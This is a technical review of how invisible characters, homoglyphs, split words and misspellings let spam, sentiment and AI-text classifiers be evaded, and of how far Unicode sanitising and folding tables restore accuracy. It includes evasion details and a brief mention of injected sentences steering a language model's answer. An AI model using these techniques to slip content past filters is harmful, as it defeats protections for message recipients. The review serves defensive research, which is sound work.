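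Any protection seems to have been specific to individual products rather than shared across a company's services. Microsoft's sentiment score collapsed, while the median score from its content moderation tool fell only from 0.99 to 0.86. Amazon's sentiment service was unaffected, but its translator changed some of its output when zero-width characters separated all the letters.

The scores are also limited evidence about ordinary sentiment analysis, because a median score is not an error rate and hateful tweets with conspicuously negative words are easier to attack in this way than mixed product reviews. Pajola and Conti told the four companies about the problem, and the services may have changed since 2021.

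### Encoding attacks on SMS spam filters

The most direct evidence about spam comes from Salman and colleagues, who used about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024, some 61% of them legitimate. They set aside the 10,000 test messages described earlier and trained seven classifiers on the rest. They then altered 300 spam messages from the test set, using code published by Boucher and colleagues, and counted how many each classifier still flagged as spam. The first seven rows below are the classifiers they trained, and the last four are public models.

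| Classifier | Unaltered spam | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% | 86.5% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 93.9% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| CNN (a convolutional network) | 85.5% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| SVM (bag of words) | 76.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| LightGBM (bag of words) | 62.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
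| Random forest (bag of words) | 61.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| maria_roberta | 99.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.9% |
| satish860_sms | 96.4% | 88.3% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| ngadou_bert | 94.1% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 52.8% |
| mrm8488_bert | 78.3% | 55.6% | 70.9% | 68.6% |

Reorderings are in the table only for comparison. Every classifier lost ground to both of the attacks that a text message can carry.

The three phone apps that Salman and colleagues tested did no better. They flagged between 78.5% and 89.6% of the unaltered spam, but only between 40.4% and 46.3% of the same messages when these contained invisible characters or homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues also report figures for the apps on reorderings, which is puzzling because the apps could only have received those messages in a corrupted form.

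Some of the starting figures need care. The 300 messages were a random sample of the 5,000 spam messages in the test set, so a classifier should catch about the same share of both. BERT, fastText and the LSTM do, but maria_roberta caught 68.2% of the full set and 99.7% of the sample, a gap too large to be due to chance. If 68% is nearer the truth, homoglyphs lowered this model's detection rate by about 50 percentage points, not 82. The SVM differs in the opposite direction, with 90.5% on the full set and 76.8% on the sample. The sample may also not have been exactly 300, since no whole number of messages out of 300 gives 94.9%, whereas all the percentages in the table fit a total of 392. These discrepancies don't undermine the main result, but the rows for BERT, fastText and the LSTM are more reliable than the others.

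Zero-width spaces, Cyrillic letters and direction controls have little in common, yet fastText flagged 33.4% of messages under each of the three attacks, and each bag-of-words model's score was also the same under all three. This would happen if the attacks had damaged nearly every word that mattered. A model that uses only whole words can't match a damaged word to its vocabulary, whatever caused the damage, so it would classify these messages as it does any message with almost no familiar words. Most of its training messages were legitimate, so the result would usually be "not spam". fastText can use runs of letters inside words, but its results look like those of a model trained without that option. Salman and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

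The LSTM was an exception. It also scored about the same under all three attacks, but at 72%. It may have learned that a message full of unknown words is often spam, since many spam messages contain odd spellings and links.

The damage an attack does also depends on how much of the message it changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text-message phishing in English and Swahili. Google's Gemini model rewrote the messages at three intensities with a mixture of homoglyphs, zero-width characters and deliberate misspellings. The results are F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which are high only when both precision and recall are high.

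| Model | Clean text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| CNN with BiLSTM | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

All five models still worked at low intensity. The two that count words, random forest and XGBoost, were already failing at medium intensity and caught almost nothing at high intensity. The performance of the two transformers, both trained on many languages, fell much less.

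The transformers faced a different attack from the other models, which put them at a disadvantage. Chiuseni and colleagues first tried untargeted changes, but these lowered the transformers' F1 by less than 3% of its starting value. So they looked inside each transformer to find the tokens it gave most weight, and altered up to ten of them. A spammer in the black-box setting could not do this, so the table probably overstates the danger to these two models.

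The comparison is limited, however, because the test set held only about 71 malicious messages, so each one accounts for 1.4 points of recall. The attack also mixed misspellings with encoding changes, so the scores don't show how much of the damage came from unusual characters. This mixture may also explain why mBERT did so much better here than Salman and colleagues' BERT did against homoglyphs alone.

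### What tokenisers remove on their own

BERT-type models seem to resist invisible characters better than RoBERTa does, and the reason is probably in the tokeniser. docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* includes the source code that Hugging Face's library runs on a text before WordPiece splits it. The code amounts to a small sanitiser:

1. It deletes U+0000, U+FFFD and every control, format, private-use and unassigned character, except tabs and line breaks.
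2. It turns every kind of whitespace into an ordinary space.
3. It puts spaces around Chinese characters.
4. If the model uses lower-case text, it applies NFD, deletes nonspacing marks such as accents, and lower-cases the rest.

The first step removes zero-width spaces and joiners. Only the fourth step removes variation selectors, and by default it runs only in BERT models that lower-case text. The code has no table of look-alike characters.

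Of the four disguised versions of "free" from the start of this section, the code restores only the one with an invisible character. It leaves the Cyrillic letter in the homoglyph version, "frеe". It returns "eerf" for the reordering and "frxee" for the deletion because it removes the control characters without applying their effects.

That matches what Boucher and colleagues found. Invisible characters had no effect on their DistilBERT sentiment model or their BERT name finder, but the other three attacks could still change the text that reached WordPiece. They suspected that the tokeniser was ignoring invisible characters, though they also considered that the models' training data might have included them. The code supports the first explanation, but this remains an inference because the code is a later version than the one they would have used in 2021, and nobody has rerun the experiment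 with the cleaning step switched off.

The results from Salman and colleagues fit less well. If their BERT used this code, zero-width characters should have left its detection rate at 99.0%, but it fell to 94.9%. The public model mrm8488_bert is even harder to explain. It lost 23 points to invisible characters and only 7 to homoglyphs, the reverse of what this code should produce. An earlier step may have turned the invisible characters into spaces, which would split words before the tokeniser could remove the characters. The attack may also have used invisible characters that the code keeps, or the models may have used other tokenisers. An engineer would need to test the whole processing chain to know whether a BERT model is safe from zero-width characters.

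SentencePiece, the tokeniser behind XLM-RoBERTa, normalises text using a rule that the developer picks when training it. The options are listed in Debian's copy of the SentencePiece documentation, *normalization.md*. The default, nmt_nfkc, combines NFKC with extra cleaning from Google's translation software, while "identity" changes nothing. SentencePiece's version of NFKC leaves out some character sequences that the full standard would convert.

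According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the extra cleaning removes control characters, tidies whitespace and replaces certain other characters. In the version described by Unity's *Class NmtNormalizer*, various special characters become ordinary spaces. If the zero-width space is one of them, a spam message with that character hidden inside "free" reaches the model with a real space in the word, as "fr ee". XLM-RoBERTa did lose more than mBERT at the highest intensity in Chiuseni and colleagues' test, but the test mixed three kinds of change, so the result cannot confirm this explanation.

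Byte-level BPE, which RoBERTa and many GPT models use, starts from the UTF-8 bytes of a text. Bytes can represent any character, so this tokeniser never needs an unknown marker, and in its usual form it deletes nothing. A zero-width space inside "free" becomes three extra bytes, E2 80 8B, between "fr" and "ee". This would explain why invisible characters worked on Boucher and colleagues' RoBERTa model and not on their BERT models, and why maria_roberta did equally badly with invisible characters and homoglyphs. Neither group tested this explanation, for example by deleting the zero-width characters and rerunning RoBERTa on the same messages.

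Homoglyphs get through all of these tokenisers. Unless an engineer adds a folding step, the model has to cope with them by itself.

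## How much accuracy sanitising restores

Tokenisers leave homoglyphs in place, so a filter needs a folding step to replace them with the letters they resemble. Very few researchers have measured how much that step helps. They have tested it directly on one kind of fraudulent email and one sentiment analyser. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of programs that detect AI-written text.

### Direct tests on fraud emails and sentiment

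Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, came closest to testing a sanitiser on spam. They studied business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. About half of their 7,990 emails were legitimate office mail, mainly from the Enron collection of 2001–2002, and the rest were frauds written by AI. Adjei and Ayivor put homoglyphs and invisible characters into 30% of the frauds.

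Adjei and Ayivor tested their sanitiser, which deletes invisible characters and uses a folding table to replace look-alikes with ordinary characters. They ran it with an empty table, a small one and a full one, and counted how many of the disguised frauds two detectors caught.

| Detector | Empty table | Small table | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost with 35 hand-made features | 50.72% | 73.91% | 93.12% |
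| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 98.55% | 98.91% | 98.91% |

CatBoost built its decision trees from features such as the number of money words, the average word length and the share of capitals. A count of money words misses "payment" if one letter is Cyrillic, and folding restores it. With the full table, CatBoost caught almost the same share of disguised frauds as of all frauds in the test set (93.76%), so the recovery was nearly complete. The gain of 42 points probably comes from folding alone, because the sanitiser, as described, deletes invisible characters even when the table is empty.

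The other detector gives more weight to words that are frequent in one email and rare in the rest, then adds up the evidence. It had almost no accuracy to regain. The percentages all fit a total of 276 disguised emails. If that is the total, the full table helped it catch exactly one more. This is more likely because the data were easy than because, as Adjei and Ayivor suggest, word-based models suffer less from single-character changes. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the bag-of-words spam filters that collapsed under the same kind of attack. This detector separated fraud from legitimate mail with an AUROC of 1.0000, and an AI's emails presumably differ from those of Enron's staff in many words besides the disguised ones, though real spam may offer fewer clues.

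The CatBoost figures also need care, because the paper elsewhere reports the model's recall on disguised fraud as 97.31%, perhaps at a different threshold, and gives no false positive rates for the three tables. One fraud that CatBoost missed had the subject "Pmnt for Johns-Deleon" and the body "Sent from my phone", with a Cyrillic е in "phone". Folding that letter to a Latin e is easy, but it would have given the detector little extra information.

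For sentiment, Pajola and Conti tested deletion on VADER, the word-list analyser they had also used to choose which words to attack. The median negativity score of their 1,094 hateful tweets was 0.35, and inserting zero-width characters lowered it to 0. After they deleted those characters, the scores had the same distribution as before the attack. If the original tweets contained no zero-width characters, deletion restored their exact text, so the scores had to match. Pajola and Conti considered the defence so simple and effective that they didn't report similar results for the commercial services.

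Nobody seems to have done the equivalent experiment on the worst-affected spam filters. Salman and colleagues measured the damage to SMS filters and tried adversarial training and voting among several models as defences, but they did not test a sanitiser.

Other papers recommend sanitising without having tested it. Chiuseni and colleagues advise Unicode normalisation for models that count words and sanitising before the tokeniser for transformers, but they propose these defences only "theoretically" and leave testing to future work. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), a study of hate-speech detectors, suggests applying the attack's own list of substitutions in reverse. That should work well when the defender has the attacker's list, but spammers don't publish theirs.

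### Nine detectors of AI-written text

The most thorough measurement is from a different task, detecting whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested nine detectors in October 2026. Seven need no labelled examples and rely on how predictable the text is to a language model. The other two, RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier, were trained on labelled text, as spam filters are.

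Shill and Nandi drew 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, spread evenly over eight subject areas, and took eleven attacked versions of each. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of one half of the clean human documents, then checked it on the other half. The Binoculars detector flagged 6 of the 720 human documents in that second half and 531 of the 720 machine-written documents. They then kept the thresholds fixed, so any change in the results came from the text. They also ran the study on a second collection, DetectRL.

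The attacks altered the human documents as well as the machine-written ones. Most earlier studies compared altered machine-written text with clean human text, which can make an attack appear to improve detection. Measured that way, zero-width characters raised the AUROC of a detector based on average log-likelihood (how probable the text is under a language model) from 0.752 to 0.996, because the detector gave high scores to any document containing them. When the human documents contained them too, the AUROC was 0.576 and the detector flagged 98% of those documents as machine-written.

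The sanitiser in this study deletes zero-width characters, folds look-alikes with the 47-pair table described earlier and then applies NFKC. The next table shows, for six of the detectors, the share of machine-written documents each one caught. The last column gives each detector's rate after sanitising as a percentage of its rate on clean text.

| Detector | Clean | Zero-width characters | Homoglyphs | Homoglyphs, sanitised (relative to clean) |
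|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 16% | 97% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 6% | 8% | 95% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 11% | 93% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 79% | 10% | 86% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 104% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

After an attack with zero-width characters, sanitising returned all nine detectors to 100% of their detection performance on clean text. It also cut the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%. The attack inserted so many characters that none of the original three-character sequences survived, but sanitising still restored 97% of documents exactly.

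Under homoglyph attacks, sanitising restored detection to between 86% and 104% of the rate on clean text. The 104% is for RADAR, which catches only 24% of machine-written text even without an attack, so the extra 4% is about seven documents. The two trained classifiers, which are the detectors most like spam filters, went from catching nothing to roughly matching their poor results on clean text.

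Extra spaces between words also reduced the RoBERTa classifier's detection to zero, even though a space is an ordinary character. Collapsing each run of spaces to one restored the classifier to 90% of its result on clean text, and the other eight detectors to 99% or 100% of theirs.

#### Why only 31% of homoglyph documents came back exactly

Detection recovered even though sanitising restored only 31% of the homoglyph documents exactly. The rest were not restored exactly because the table, as mentioned earlier, lacks the Cyrillic look-alike of capital I. RAID's attack replaces capital I with either that letter or a Greek one, which the table includes. If the attack chooses between them at random, a document with two capital I's is restored exactly only one time in four. The table reversed all other substitutions correctly, and 99.3% of the substituted characters overall.

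The 31% figure counts only exactly restored documents, so it excludes a document with one wrong letter even though a detector can still classify it correctly. If sanitising had helped only the exactly restored documents, Fast-DetectGPT would have caught 69% of them and 8% of the rest, or about 27% in total. It actually caught about 66%. Leftover Cyrillic letters may still explain why recovery fell a little short of 100% for most detectors, because a detector based on predictability would assign a very low probability to a stray Cyrillic letter in an English sentence.

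The 86–104% range is close to a best case, because the table covers nearly all the characters that RAID's attack uses. On DetectRL, whose attack also uses other characters, the same table reversed only 61.8% of substitutions. Detection recovered to between 16% and 91% of its level on clean text, though that attack also swaps words, which no folding table can undo. Unicode's full list reversed 98.0% of DetectRL's substitutions, but it did not restore detection either, and it alters more clean text.

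#### A second test on the same collection

Mady and colleagues sanitised the input to their own detector on RAID's official test, again with a threshold that flags 1% of human text. The detector then caught 96.98% of machine-written documents under both the zero-width character and homoglyph attacks, the same as on clean text, as expected when sanitising makes the attacked and clean documents identical. Sanitising improved detection for only these two of the twelve classes.

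Mady and colleagues give the rates before sanitising as 1.12% and 11.05%, but this comparison seems to mix two versions of the detector. Two classes with rates that low would pull an average over twelve classes down by about 15 points. Without sanitising, the version that reached 96.98% was only 3.39 points below its clean result, because it had been trained on the attacks. A version trained on sanitised text was 15.80 points below. Sanitising the input helps less when a model has already learned to handle these characters. It raised average detection from 93.78% to 96.57% for the first version and from 79.48% to 94.52% for the second.

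### NFKC against a lookup table

These sanitisers combine several steps, so it is unclear from their results which step restored accuracy. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested two of the steps separately. They replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with homoglyphs, about 60 per text, and 41% of the texts then got past a RoBERTa detector. NFKC left that figure at 41%, while mapping common look-alikes to Latin letters with a lookup table reduced it to 2%.

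NFKC failed because it replaces a character only if Unicode lists a simpler equivalent for it, called a decomposition, and no Cyrillic letter decomposes into a Latin one. *Data interference* (2025), a study of unusual characters in linguists' text collections, points out that Unicode's equivalences depend on what characters mean, and that homoglyphs differ in meaning.

The Consortium guarantees that normalised forms will not change, so NFKC cannot later be revised to merge the two letters. Merging them would also turn ordinary Russian words into mixtures of Latin and Cyrillic. The advice from Chiuseni and colleagues to deal with homoglyphs through Unicode normalisation therefore works only if "normalisation" includes a confusables table.

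NFKC helps with the characters it was designed for. *TokSuite* compared language models on questions written in full-width, script-style, double-struck and other decorated letters. The model whose tokeniser applies NFKC lost 9% of its accuracy on average, while seven others lost 58% to 62%. For full-width letters alone, the losses were 7% with NFKC and 54% to 73% without it. The task was question answering rather than classification, but full-width text such as "ｆｒｅｅ" poses the same problem for a spam filter.

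Creanga and Dinu tested one detector on English text. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated, and folding cannot correct such errors.

### Reading the text from a picture

Boucher and colleagues tested optical character recognition on Facebook's English-to-French translation model. They took the 500 attacked sentences that they had already made with each of their four techniques and put them through three steps:

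1. A program carried out the control characters, so that backspaces erased letters and direction controls changed the order.
2. The program drew the result as an image in a font called Unifont.
3. Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that they had tuned for Unifont, turned the image back into text.

Ordinary rule-based sanitising followed by OCR stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the homoglyph attacks. The rule-based step was probably the main reason the reordering and deletion attacks failed. OCR dealt with the invisible characters and most of the homoglyphs.

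OCR still failed to correct some homoglyphs, and it protected the models less as an attack used more of them. Characters that look identical give OCR identical input, so the failures must have involved characters that only resemble a Latin letter. Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from Unicode's list, which contains many such characters.

The defence also made translations of clean sentences worse, because Tesseract sometimes misread unaltered text. The baseline BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, fell by 6.2%. A classifier might suffer less, since it returns one label for the whole text and can often do without one misread word, but the experiment did not test classification. The experiment also gave OCR an advantage by using a single font that Tesseract had been tuned to read.

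### What carries over to spam and sentiment models

The table pairs each attack with each operation used alone. "M" marks a measured result, "D" marks a result that follows from the operation's definition, and "untested" marks cells where neither applies.

| Attack | Delete zero-width characters | NFKC | Fold look-alikes | Collapse spaces | Apply control characters | OCR after applying controls |
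|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | repairs (M) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | repairs (M) |
| Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs | no effect (D) | no effect (M) | repairs what the table lists (M) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | repairs most (M) |
| Full-width and styled letters | no effect (D) | repairs most (M) | repairs what the table lists (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | untested |
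| Extra spaces | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | repairs most (M) | no effect (D) | untested |
| Reordering | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | repairs (D) | repairs (M) |
| Deletion with backspaces | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | no effect (D) | repairs (D) | repairs (M) |

The guarantee described earlier holds for any classifier, so removing zero-width characters restores all the accuracy lost to them. In the SMS tests by Salman and colleagues, fastText should go from catching 33.4% of spam with invisible characters back to 96.9%. LightGBM should go from 6.6% to 62.8%, its rate on unaltered spam. BERT still caught 94.9% of the altered spam, so it should regain only about four points. On the tweets that Pajola and Conti attacked, the word-based networks' error rate should fall from about 37% to about 7%. These recoveries are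 predictions, and they assume that the sanitiser deletes every invisible character the attacks used.

The homoglyph percentages are harder to carry over, because recovery depends on whether the table contains the homoglyphs used in the attack. Salman and colleagues used the attack code of Boucher and colleagues, who chose their homoglyphs from Unicode's lists. One published example of the attack replaces j with U+03F3, i with U+0456 and h with U+04BB. The 47-pair table contains only the replacement for i. Folding with it would probably raise BERT's detection of homoglyph spam above 41.3%, but there is no good basis for estimating how close it would get to 99.0%.

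Message length also makes the estimate harder. The documents in Shill and Nandi's study had at least 30 words, so a detector could usually work despite one unrepaired letter. A text message may contain only one or two words that mark it as spam. If a spammer writes "Іnvoice" with the Cyrillic capital that the table lacks, a bag-of-words filter will not recognise the word.

A small experiment would settle this. It would pass the 300 altered spam messages from the SMS study and the 5,000 legitimate messages from the same test set through a character-folding table, then run the existing filters on both sets.

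## Attacks that pass through a sanitiser

An attacker can get past a sanitiser with ordinary letters and spaces, which it doesn't change, or with an unusual character that its rules don't cover. Other attacks exploit text that the sanitiser keeps but the reader's screen hides, or text that the sanitiser deletes but the screen shows.

### Spam written in ordinary characters

"Fr ee", "fere" and "fr3e" contain only ASCII characters, and almost every operation described earlier leaves them unchanged. One exception is the full Unicode table, whose rule for the digit 1 gives "c1aim" and "claim" the same skeleton.

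Salman and colleagues tried six visible edits on the spam messages they had used for the encoding attacks. They edited only words from a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, either changing one character or replacing the whole word. The table gives the share of spam each classifier still caught. The first three rows are phone apps, the next four are models Salman and colleagues trained, and the last two are public models.

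| Classifier | Unaltered | Space inside word | Letter added | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Digit or symbol for letter | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 58.3% | 69.7% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
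| fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 73.5% | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 49.7% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| SVM | 76.8% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 18.1% | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| ngadou_bert | 94.1% | 62.0% | 56.6% | 70.9% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 52.0% |
| mrm8488_bert | 78.3% | 81.1% | 89.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 87.2% | 85.2% |

Splitting words hurt the apps almost as much as invisible characters did. Mezo caught 47.3% of the spam with split words and 42.6% of the spam with invisible characters. Salman and colleagues' BERT model hardly suffered, but another BERT model, ngadou_bert, lost between 23 and 42 points. They trained theirs on about 57,000 messages from the same collection as the test messages, which may have helped it more than its architecture did.

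The exception in the table is mrm8488_bert, which caught more spam after every edit. A search for edits that fool that model is unlikely to have produced messages it catches more easily, so the edits were probably not tailored to each classifier. An attacker who did tailor them could do more damage than the table shows.

Attackers can also change word boundaries throughout a message. Kahu and Ahuja's *All You Need is "Leet"* tested this on hateful tweets with Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Removing every space moved 79.8% of the tweets out of the "toxic" class, and replacing the spaces with underscores moved 78.5%. Swapping letters in the most toxic words moved only 31.2%, and zero-width characters moved 46.9%. On this service, both changes to the spaces therefore worked better than zero-width characters, even with no sanitiser to remove them. The experiments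 seem to date from about 2019, and Perspective has probably changed since.

*All You Need is "Love"* (2018), another study of hate-speech detectors, gives the likely reason. Without spaces, a word-based model receives the whole message as one unfamiliar token, while a character-based model loses only the spaces. The study also notes that a word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places. Five seven-letter words, each left whole or split once, can therefore be written in 7⁵, or 16,807, ways, which is too many for a fixed list.

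Misspellings also change where a tokeniser splits a word. *TokSuite* found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be affected more, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers that already use small pieces split the misspelled word much as they split the original.

### Sentiment models and single letters

The best-known result for sentiment comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), which attacked a BERT model that labelled sentences from film reviews positive or negative. The attack could swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It left the first and last letters of each word unchanged and skipped short words and common function words. For each sentence, it tried the permitted edits one by one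 until the label changed.

One edit per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. In one example, swapping two letters in "beautiful" changed a film review's predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

The accuracy of a network that used whole words fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%, while that of one that used single characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a word-based model treats most misspellings as the same unknown token, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. BERT and the character-based network receive a different input for each misspelling, and one of those inputs may change the label.

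This seems to contradict the SMS results, where the word-based SVM did worst and BERT did best, but the attacks were different. Salman and colleagues damaged keywords throughout a message, which leaves a word-based model with few words it can match. They apparently did not search for each model's weak points. Pruthi and colleagues damaged only one word but searched thoroughly for weak points. They note that a real attacker may get only a few attempts, so their figures are for the worst case.

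More recent work on sentiment has mostly measured accidental errors. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated typing mistakes in SST-2, the film-review collection used by Jones and colleagues. At the highest typo rate, 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy and received 29.8% more tokens per review. Its accuracy would have fallen to near 73% if it started at about 92%, the figure from another of their experiments on the same task. A single chosen letter did more damage in 2019 than these random typos, though the two groups trained their models differently. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) also found that typos changed a sentiment model's predictions noticeably more than synonyms did.

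Larger models seem to be less affected by random typos, but the evidence is from other tasks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models that choose between fixed options. Typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% by one with 9 billion. In medical triage, at most 3% of decisions changed even in the smaller model, because each patient description still contained enough clues, but a short text message has fewer clues to begin with.

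However, a model's size and its accuracy on clean text don't reliably predict how well it handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested language models on requests to a digital assistant. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model of similar size. None of these experiments repeats the 2019 attack on a current model, so they are better evidence about accidental typos than about deliberate attacks.

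### Replacing words with synonyms

Synonyms pass through a sanitiser because they contain no wrong letters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, which cut the share of machine-written documents that the Binoculars detector caught from 74% to 30%. Sanitising restored none of the documents exactly, and their overlap with the originals in three-character sequences was 0.689 before sanitising and 0.688 after. No character rule could do better, because restoring the text requires knowing which words the writer first used.

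The result for Binoculars doesn't carry over directly to spam. Binoculars flags predictable text, and machine-written text consists largely of likely words, so swapping in less likely synonyms makes it look human. The two trained detectors, RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier, are closer to spam filters. Shill and Nandi describe them as nearly unaffected, and their AUROC fell by less than 0.03. But at the fixed threshold, RADAR's detection rate fell from 24% to 16% and the RoBERTa classifier's from 23% to 17%, relative drops of about a third and a quarter.

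The last column of the SMS table is closer to the case of spam. Word replacement lowered BERT's score by 1.8 points and Mezo's by 17.1. But Salman and colleagues chose replacements whose vectors were close to the original word's. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so some of the altered messages may no longer have contained the same offer.

### Unusual characters that no rule covers

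Homoglyphs can get through a sanitiser because no table of look-alikes is complete. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to measure how similar two characters look. They had few labelled examples, so they relied on the fact that two characters picked at random almost never look alike. The network learned to give similar vectors to different drawings of one character and dissimilar vectors to different characters. They then compared 116,294 characters with one another and kept the pairs above a similarity threshold they had picked by hand.

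Unicode's list contained about 5,000 single characters at the time, and the network proposed 8,452 additions. Deng and colleagues checked only a small sample of these candidate homoglyphs, in which many seemed genuine and some were wrong. They also say that Unicode's list under-represents Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, so many of the additions may resemble characters from those scripts and be useless for disguising English. But they did find unlisted look-alikes of Latin letters, and an attacker needs only a few.

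Unicode has also added about 29,000 characters since that study, so a table becomes less complete each year unless someone updates it. But rare characters can expose an attack, because a phone without a suitable font typically shows an empty box, which the reader notices. Deng and colleagues had to leave out more than 27,000 of the 143,859 characters then in Unicode because none of their fonts from Google, Windows and macOS could draw them.

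Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how a sanitiser performs against characters that its rules do not cover. The model, Laya, receives a text and a question and chooses one of 3 to 12 named options. The 566 test items included 106 sentiment judgements, but the task was not spam detection. Language models wrote both the texts and the correct labels. An attack on the characters counted as successful if the model answered an item correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

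The researchers wrote two sanitisers before seeing any results. They based the "frozen" one on only some of their attack types, including Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code to prove that they had not changed it later. They wrote the "informed" one with the full list of attack types in mind, and it also handled Greek look-alikes, full-width letters, variation selectors, accents and all format characters.

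A set of 12 Unicode tricks that were not used to build the frozen sanitiser succeeded on 34.9% of items without a sanitiser, 23.7% with the frozen one and 1.5% with the informed one. Neither sanitiser changed accuracy on the unaltered items. These figures are for a version of Laya that Khan and Akhil P had trained further. Results for the public version were similar, at 36.2%, 25.2% and 2.3%.

The frozen sanitiser seems to have done almost nothing about characters for which it had no rule, such as full-width letters, which had made the model lose 71% of its correct answers. The average loss over the 12 tricks did fall from 34.9% to 23.7%, but two of the tricks seem to have just used more of the characters that the sanitiser already handled. The model had lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space followed every character, and 57% when a Cyrillic look-alike replaced every possible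 letter. Undoing only those two losses would lower the average by (72 + 57) ÷ 12, or about 10.8 points, which is nearly all of the actual 11.2-point drop.

The informed sanitiser's 1.5% is what a defender can expect after guessing every type of character in advance. Khan and Akhil P call its results an upper bound and do not count them as a test on unseen attacks. The informed sanitiser did not help against attacks that used ordinary characters. When they added sentences that told the model which option to choose, disguised with changes such as digits in place of letters, the attacks succeeded on 15.5% of items both without a sanitiser and with the informed one.

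### Text that the screen and the sanitiser treat differently

An email's formatting can make some of its text invisible, for example by giving it the same colour as the background. The hidden text consists of ordinary letters, so a sanitiser that works on characters keeps it, and the classifier receives it along with the visible message. The phishing emails with hidden random strings described earlier show that attackers use this method, but not how many of the emails got past a filter because of it.

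The nearest measurement comes from Khan and Akhil P, who added irrelevant text to their items. When they put a hundred words of neutral office announcements after the real text, the model lost 17% of its correct answers. They did not hide these words, but a classifier that receives only characters would get the same input if formatting had hidden them. The sanitisers did not help. Across all the attacks that added large amounts of text, including some that named the attacker's preferred option, the attack success rate was 21.6% with no sanitiser, 21.4% with the frozen one and 26.6% with the informed one.

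The opposite mismatch occurs when a sanitiser removes text that the reader can see. A sanitiser that deletes all non-ASCII characters removes full-width letters, and one that deletes letters followed by backspaces removes visible text if the recipient's software ignores the backspaces. In both cases, the sanitiser lets an attacker hide text that the classifier would otherwise have received.

Text messages offer fewer such opportunities. An SMS has no formatting to hide text with, and direction controls did not survive in the phone tests by Salman and colleagues.

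### Whether sanitising only moves the attacker

One objection to sanitising is that attackers will switch to visible edits. The SMS results allow a rough test of this. The next table compares the share of spam caught under the most damaging attack before and after sanitising. It assumes that the sanitiser completely undoes invisible characters and homoglyphs, and that the attacker always uses the remaining edit that works best against the classifier. It leaves out reordering, which does not survive delivery.

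| Classifier | Most damaging attack, no sanitiser | Most damaging visible edit, after sanitising | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.3% | 94.1% | 52.8 |
| fastText | 33.4% | 70.7% | 37.3 |
| satish860_sms | 36.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| VeroSMS | 40.4% | 54.8% | 14.4 |
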